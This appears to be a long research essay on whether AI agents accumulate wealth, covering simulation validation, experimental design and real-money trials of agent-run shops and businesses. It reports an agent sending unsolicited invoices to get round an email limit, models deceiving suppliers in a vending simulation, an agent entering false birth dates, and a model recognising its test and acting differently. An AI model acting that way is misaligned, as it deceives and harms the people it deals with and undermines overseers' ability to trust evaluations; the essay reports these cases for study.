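The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff doubts that candidate explanations are worth much when there are so many of them. *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* examines a model of the Ancestral Puebloans, who farmed maize in Long House Valley, Arizona, from about 800 to 1300. The model uses data on the valley's climate, groundwater and soil to simulate where households settle, how much they harvest and when they die. Its best run roughly follows the archaeological record, but the simulated population is too large early on and, unlike the real one, does not disappear around 1300.

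Even a perfect fit would not have been enough for Grüne-Yanoff, because indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well. The modellers got similar results when they simulated individuals instead of households. Narrowing the possible histories down to two or three would be progress, but a model that leaves thousands explains very little. He contrasts the model with a simulation of a car crash, which does explain the damage because it uses well-confirmed laws of motion and measured properties of the car. Nobody has, or can now collect, comparable evidence about how Puebloan households made decisions.

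Grüne-Yanoff calls this abundance of possible explanations an embarrassment. Epstein calls it "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment" and proposes to search for more explanations. In the inverse approach, which gives the 2023 essay its title, researchers specify the pattern and the basic components of rules, and an evolutionary algorithm looks for combinations that produce the pattern. Such a search could show how many sets of rules lead to a given distribution of wealth without acquisitive agents.

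Wealth illustrates Grüne-Yanoff's problem well. Burda and colleagues describe several ways to get a Pareto tail. Multiplicative luck produces one if wealth cannot fall below a minimum and the growth factors average less than 1. It also does so if agents pass some wealth from richer to poorer, or if a government takes the same percentage from everyone and shares the proceeds equally. In each case something limits how far luck can spread fortunes apart, but the mechanisms are quite different, and the tail alone does not show which one produced it.

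Epstein and Grüne-Yanoff agree that reproducing a skewed distribution does not establish its cause. Grüne-Yanoff's pessimism about finding the cause is less warranted for language-model agents than for Long House Valley. Researchers can no longer observe the Puebloans who lived there, but they can rerun a language model with a different prompt, a different endowment or further training. The simulated and deployed agents may also use the same model, in which case researchers need not guess the agent's rules.

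Another of Grüne-Yanoff's objections still applies. He points out that the Puebloan model assumes that settlers follow the same rules of behaviour as they colonise an empty valley, crowd it, slowly decline and leave. An experiment in one of these situations might not predict behaviour in the others. If researchers tested every situation directly, he adds, they would no longer need the simulation. Similarly, a tendency measured in AI agents in one simulated town could disappear or get stronger in a market with different rules.

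### Checking simulations that use language models

Language models have made agents' behaviour more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that these models may make it even harder to check whether a simulation is right. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, and the same input can produce different answers. Models also reproduce stereotypes from their training text. That text includes social science, so an apparent discovery may be a published result the model has learned.

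One review covered 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to simulate human social behaviour. About half compared their results with objective outside evidence, which is more than older simulations usually did. But 15 relied entirely on subjective judgments, such as whether a conversation looked believable to human raters or to another language model. Most drew their conclusions from a single run. A single run of the multiplicative economy above would be almost useless for detecting the acquisitive agent.

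Larooij and Törnberg propose that, at minimum, a check of a model should address the mechanism the model is meant to study, use evidence from outside the model, and cover several runs. A study of wealth would fail the first requirement if it showed only that its agents talk like real shopkeepers.

Cost is one reason researchers run too few simulations. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation of 100 agents that each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, with 100 tokens of input and 100 of output per interaction. At June 2025 prices, a run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a more capable one. An experiment that tried every combination of 10 values for each of two settings, with 10 repetitions, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000 or $100,000. The 16 pairs in the example would cost $160 or $3,200.

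Defenders of these simulations think the problems can be solved. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) point to cases in which models predicted human behaviour well. In the largest test they cite, covering 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in treatment effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. Ordinary people predicted 84%. In another study, simulated versions of 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

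Anthis and colleagues also describe failures. In one game, players ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. People choose a wide range of numbers, with a median of 17, while the language models in one study almost always chose 19 or 20. Small changes in a prompt can change the results a lot, and a model may produce the results the researcher appears to want. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend the method for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm, and expect wider uses as models improve. Larooij and Törnberg also think early, exploratory work is perhaps the most productive use.

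The evidence that language models can simulate people is good, but it comes mostly from surveys and experiments in which each simulated person answers alone. Predicting an average answer correctly does not ensure that 100 agents will trade realistically for half a year, since small errors can compound. A model that gets the average right but whose answers vary too little will also get the distribution of wealth wrong.

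Much of this argument is about whether language models can stand in for people. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, and they list resource concentration among the things to look for. If the agents are the subject, they don't need to resemble human shopkeepers. An agent that always asks for 19 or 20 points is still worth studying as an AI agent, even though it imitates a person poorly.

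This removes only one validation problem. Researchers still have to repeat their runs and find out what caused the result, and they now need outside evidence about how AI agents behave in use. Lee and colleagues want societies in which researchers can adjust features such as autonomy and governance separately. They also want large populations with sustained interaction, but acknowledge that too much complexity makes causes hard to isolate. It would make sense to study acquisitive tendencies by starting with a simple economy and adding features one at a time, as Epstein and Axtell did.

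### How to test for the tendency itself

The most direct test would vary the agents' tendency to acquire resources and keep everything else the same. Researchers could vary it with instructions, further training, or a steering vector, which changes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They would need to test several strengths, including zero, and assign them to agents at random so that the acquisitive agents did not also start with the best shops.

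Researchers should first confirm that the instructions they give agents change behaviour. In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices, so a null result in a large simulation might only mean that the agents ignored their instructions. A suitable check would put one agent in a world with plenty of food, a known end date and no rivals, and measure how much it gathers beyond what it needs. A separate group of agents should get an irrelevant instruction of the same length, in case any change of wording alters their behaviour.

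The experiment also needs two kinds of null agents. The first kind would choose at random among the permitted actions, like Gode and Sunder's traders, to show how much inequality the rules and luck create. The second would use the same language model with the treatment set to zero. The difference in inequality between the two groups would show what the model's ordinary behaviour adds, and further differences at higher treatment strengths would show the effect of the tendency.

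A full ledger would show where an acquisitive agent's extra wealth came from. If the agent ends up with 50 units more than its untreated counterpart, it might have produced all 50 by working longer, or taken them from other agents or from simulated people. Its final balance is the same either way, but the effects on everyone else differ. The ledger should cover businesses, owners and any government, and record each agent's model, so that researchers can add up holdings in more than one way.

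Testing whether the lead compounds requires runs of different lengths. In the multiplicative example, the average gap in log wealth is 0.25 after 25 steps, 1 after 100 and 4 after 400. If the gap in the actual simulation stopped growing, the agents might have run out of things to buy, or the others might have adapted. Longer runs need not increase the total number of steps. Sixty-three pairs of 25 steps, 16 pairs of 100 and 4 pairs of 400 each come to about 1,600 steps for each version of the economy. For the same total, fewer but longer runs give more information about compounding and less about how results vary with the starting conditions.

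Researchers should run the experiment both with populations in which only some agents are acquisitive and with populations in which all are. A mixed population shows whether acquisitive agents get ahead of the rest. If all the agents are acquisitive, no one may get ahead, but they could exhaust a shared pool or leave less for the people in the economy. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with models from several companies, since a result from one company's models could reflect a quirk of their training.

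With so many possible comparisons, some will look significant by chance. If a researcher tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the tendency affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Anthis and colleagues encourage researchers to register the predictions of their simulations in advance. For this experiment, the registered outcomes could be the acquisitive group's share of wealth and the amount left for everyone else.

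Earlier experiments contain parts of this design. Hansen and colleagues varied the agents' stated goal, and Foguelman and colleagues limited how much their rule-following agents could take. The Pokhara town has a complete ledger, matched seeds, three horizons and two language models, but no treatment that varies how strongly the agents pursue wealth. Adding one, along with agents that act at random, would help to show whether any of the agents that save are hoarding.

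## Agents that handle real money, and how their situation differs

Researchers have also given language-model agents real money to run shops and start businesses. Most have lost money, so the trials provide little evidence about accumulation. They do show what limits an agent outside a simulation, such as the cost of running the model, a shortage of customers, and people who can stop it.

### Shops with an agent in charge

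In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose stock and set prices, while people from the AI safety company Andon Labs filled the shelves. It was told to make a profit, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid.

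Newer Claude models then took over, with better tools and instructions to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. This leniency is close to the opposite of an acquisitive tendency, and Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice.

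Customers can exploit such an agent. When Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop, they twice persuaded Claudius to cut all its prices to zero, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). But the office shop seems to have kept improving. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) in June that he doubted people could run it much better.

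Andon Labs has had less success with a café in Stockholm, where Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manages human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about a month and made $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was for setting up the café. But in November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

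Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, which made Mona forget old orders when they no longer fit. Giving Mona a reliable stock list would test whether the cause was forgetting or hoarding, because the list should stop the over-ordering only if Mona was forgetting.

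### Businesses that agents started themselves

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740, and running the models cost about $2,800 more, for a total loss of nearly $3,200. The running costs averaged $400 per agent, so the average agent would have gone broke if it had paid for its own computing. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which one agent took over an existing phone app for 24 hours, lost $447 and brought in no new revenue.

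Almost all of the seven agents spent most of their time asleep, one of them for over 40 hours in a row. But an agent running on Qwen 3.8 pursued money aggressively. It offered to check people's software code, and when it reached its limit for sending emails, it sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. If recipients had paid 3% of that, the agent would have more than doubled its starting balance. After people complained about spam, Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. The agent was following an instruction to make as much money as it could, so its behaviour is not evidence that agents try to accumulate money without such an instruction.

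Andon Labs ran a larger test at the end of November 2026. Three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the totals, which leave out the cost of running the models:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
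|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

An agent that did nothing would have kept its $1,000 and finished ahead of all 15 businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally.

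If each business's final wealth was $1,000 minus its loss, the Gini coefficient among the 15 rose from 0 to about 0.09. The richest business, with $982, had sold nothing, and the poorest, with $497, had made two sales. The ranking mostly reflects how little each business spent.

Claude Fable 5.2 lost $1,013 in total, but it was closer to running a viable business than that figure makes it seem. Its customers all came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $940 more, almost enough to cover the loss, although filling the extra orders would have cost something. Agents may therefore start to make a profit fairly soon, and it will then matter who receives that profit.

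### The same models in a simulation

Agents make far more money in Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. GPT-6 Astra leads the September 2026 rankings with an average final balance of $15,515, 31 times its starting money. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

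The simulation is easier in some ways than the real-money tests. The agent already has a machine in a place with customers, while the agents in Make Me a Million-Bench had to think of a product and find buyers. The final balance also leaves out the cost of running the model, which typically generates 60 to 100 million tokens over the year, or $600 to $1,000 worth at $10 per million tokens.

Some of the simulated profit might also be impossible to keep in reality. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories for negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier could refuse further orders or sue.

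Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its test as Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from a paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, placed only orders too small for wholesale prices, and came 12th. With real money, the same model advertised heavily and made almost all the sales. The tasks are too different for a clean comparison, but an agent that is cautious in a simulation may be less cautious elsewhere.

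### Who keeps the money

A simulated agent usually owns what it earns. A deployed agent is not a legal person and can't own anything, so its earnings belong to a person or a company. For example, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners of Andon Market, a shop in the city, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Any profit Luna makes would belong to the owners.

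Consumer agents usually have even less to accumulate. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can buy things through whatever accounts their users connect. If a Dot saves its user $15 on a bicycle, the $15 stays in the user's account. A Gini coefficient among the agents would be meaningless, because every Dot could own nothing while some users gained much more than others. Because users keep the money, simulations in which agents keep their earnings overestimate how much agents themselves will accumulate.

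Simulated economies may underestimate how much the developers of agents will accumulate, because most of the simulations include no developers. OpenAI offers Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A million such subscribers would pay it $240 million a year, whether or not their agents saved them any money. In Wossnig's simulated country, such payments added up until the foreign company that licensed its AI there owned most of the country's capital.

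An agent's business cannot compound if its owner withdraws the profit every month. Simulations that reinvest profits automatically therefore overestimate compounding in the agents' accounts whenever owners withdraw money.

The owner's wealth can still compound if the owner reinvests elsewhere, even if no agent has an account of its own. For example, a developer can spend subscription revenue on training a better model, which may attract more subscribers. A simulation without that feedback could underestimate how concentrated wealth becomes.

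The real-money trials don't show how payments or balances are distributed among the agents people already use. Each trial involves one business or a handful, usually under the organisers' supervision. A useful measurement would have to track money through the accounts of users, sellers and developers, because the agents' own balances could all be zero.

### Rivals and copies

Profits attract competitors. Suppose a type of online shop brings in $1,000 a month in total, the sellers share it equally, and each has fixed costs of $100 a month. A single seller makes a profit of $900, five sellers make $100 each, and ten make no profit. If new sellers can enter the real market cheaply, a simulation with a fixed number of sellers will overestimate how long one of them can stay ahead.

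Competition had a similar effect in Vending-Bench. Andon Labs compared models that ran a machine alone with the same models competing at one location:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The richest model's average balance fell from 1.56 to 1.33 times the poorest's, so competition made the results more equal as well as lower. Collusion could have protected the sellers' profits, but these models did not collude. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier simulation with other models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

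Rivals can also copy a successful agent, often by paying for the same model, and they can gain a lot by doing so. OPPO AI Agent Team's *EcoGym* (2026) reports results for nine models in an open version of the vending simulation, with average final net worths from $933 to $11,272. If nine people each used a different one of these models, the Gini coefficient among them would be about 0.48, even though the models ran separate businesses and could not take anything from one another.

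If all nine people switched to Gemini-3-Pro, which did best, the Gini would be only about 0.05, because its results varied by about 9% from run to run. In a shared market, the nine copies would also compete for the same customers, so each would probably make less than $11,272. Simulations that give each agent fixed abilities therefore overestimate lasting inequality between users who are free to switch and can afford to.

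The company that owns the best model may gain from the same switching, because it can raise its price to capture part of the extra profit. Competing with it is much harder than opening an online shop, because training a leading model is expensive. Its lead may still be limited to some tasks, since no model came first in all three *EcoGym* tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, made only $1,844 in the vending business but was the best at attracting users to a content platform.

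### One model in many accounts

Copying also puts more money under the influence of the same model. CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, a consumer agent from Meta that competes with Dots. Suppose 10 million agents each handle $300 of purchases a month, and a quirk of their shared model makes them send an extra 1% of that spending to one seller. Each user would barely notice the $3, but the seller would receive an extra $30 million a month.

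Simulations tend to underestimate how much shared models could concentrate spending, for two reasons. A simulation of 100 agents can show how copies of a model behave together, but it may leave out the companies that decide which model millions of agents run on. Researchers would also miss the concentration if they counted only each agent's balance.

After Claudius's first month, Anthropic raised a related concern that similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, causing cascading problems. In a small example from the second phase, the chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same blind spots, which helps explain why it was such a poor check on Claudius's generosity. If many agents shared a tendency to be acquisitive instead, supervising them with more copies of the same model could fail in the same way.

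### Laws, banks and people who intervene

A simulated agent can do whatever its program allows, while a deployed agent also depends on employees, banks, email providers and courts. Claudius and its executive were about to agree to a contract on the future price of onions until an Anthropic employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing a worker at Andon Market who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

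Simulations without these limits are likely to overestimate what agents can accumulate. The limits are imperfect, though. Qwen's agent started sending invoices to get around its email limit. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to. Weak checks could even favour dishonest agents if they get accounts that honest ones don't.

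A limited simulation can also understate concentration. Food was the main thing to buy in the Pokhara town, so a large balance gave an agent few new opportunities. A company that uses agents in the real economy can use its profits to buy more computing power, hire staff, secure loans or acquire other companies. The Pokhara results provide little evidence about what agents would do with money there.

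### Do ownership and competition solve the problem?

There is a strong argument that AI agents will not accumulate wealth, however unequal simulated agents become. A deployed agent's earnings belong to someone else, who can withdraw the money, switch to another model or close the account. If the agent finds a profitable business, rivals can copy the business and bring prices down, which passes much of the gain to customers. Developers also compete for users, so users would replace an agent that kept too much for itself.

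The trials support part of this argument. Bottleneck Labs could end an agent's business whenever it wanted, and every business in Make Me a Million-Bench would have ended with more money by leaving its funds in the bank. Agents in 2026 are not close to building fortunes of their own.

Ownership keeps an agent under control only if the owner knows what it is doing and can stop it in time. Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen's agent only after strangers complained, and by then it had already sent its invoices. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model did not seem to notice that their agents were getting worse prices. Someone who lets an agent make thousands of purchases a month will probably check only a few of them, so the agent could effectively control money that the person still legally owns.

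Competition also limits concentration among agents more than among people and companies. If a million agents compete but all use the same company's model, the company may get rich even if none of the agents do. Ownership and competition are therefore good reasons to doubt that individual agents will accumulate money as simulated ones do, but weaker reasons to expect the gains to spread widely.

### Planned markets and equal budgets

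In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues offer two ways to compare these settings. The first is permeability, or how closely an agent economy is connected to the human one. The second is origin, which is intentional if someone designed the economy and emergent if it arose as people adopted agents for their own reasons.

The Pokhara town is intentional, and it is impermeable because nobody outside it loses money when a simulated café fails. Project Deal was intentional but permeable. Dots and Muse belong to an emergent, permeable economy. Tomašev and colleagues note that this amounts to agents taking part in the human economy. Such an economy would be difficult to seal off, because its permeability depends on the choices of many people and companies, and none of them controls it alone.

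Tomašev and colleagues give two main reasons to worry about such an economy. A crisis among agents could spread before people could react, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading seems to have set off a sudden fall in share prices. Differences in agents' abilities could also make people more unequal, because more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users and can negotiate far more often than people do. At 600 deals instead of 6, for example, an advantage of $2.50 per deal adds up to $1,500 instead of $15.

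A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation if regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest auctions based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Every user would receive the same amount of this currency, and their agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits. Ana's agent pays 70 for an hour on a fast computer, and Ben's agent pays 40 for access to a database. Ana now has the computer time and 30 credits, while Ben has the database access and 60 credits. This result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would trade everything they now have for what the other has. Their purchases differ because they want different things. If Ana had started with 1,000 credits, her agent could have outbid Ben's for both the computer time and the database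 access.

Equal budgets remove differences in starting wealth but not in ability. In Project Deal, every agent had $100 to spend, but agents using the stronger model still got better prices. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might bid more effectively in the auctions they propose or make better use of what they win. They also note that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other way to have their preferences counted.

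How often the auctions give out new credits, and whether unspent credits expire, would also matter. If Ana and Ben each get 100 new credits every month and unspent credits expire, neither can turn an early win into a larger budget. If they can save credits or exchange them for money, the winner of one auction can bring more to the next, and the inequality that equal budgets removed could gradually return.
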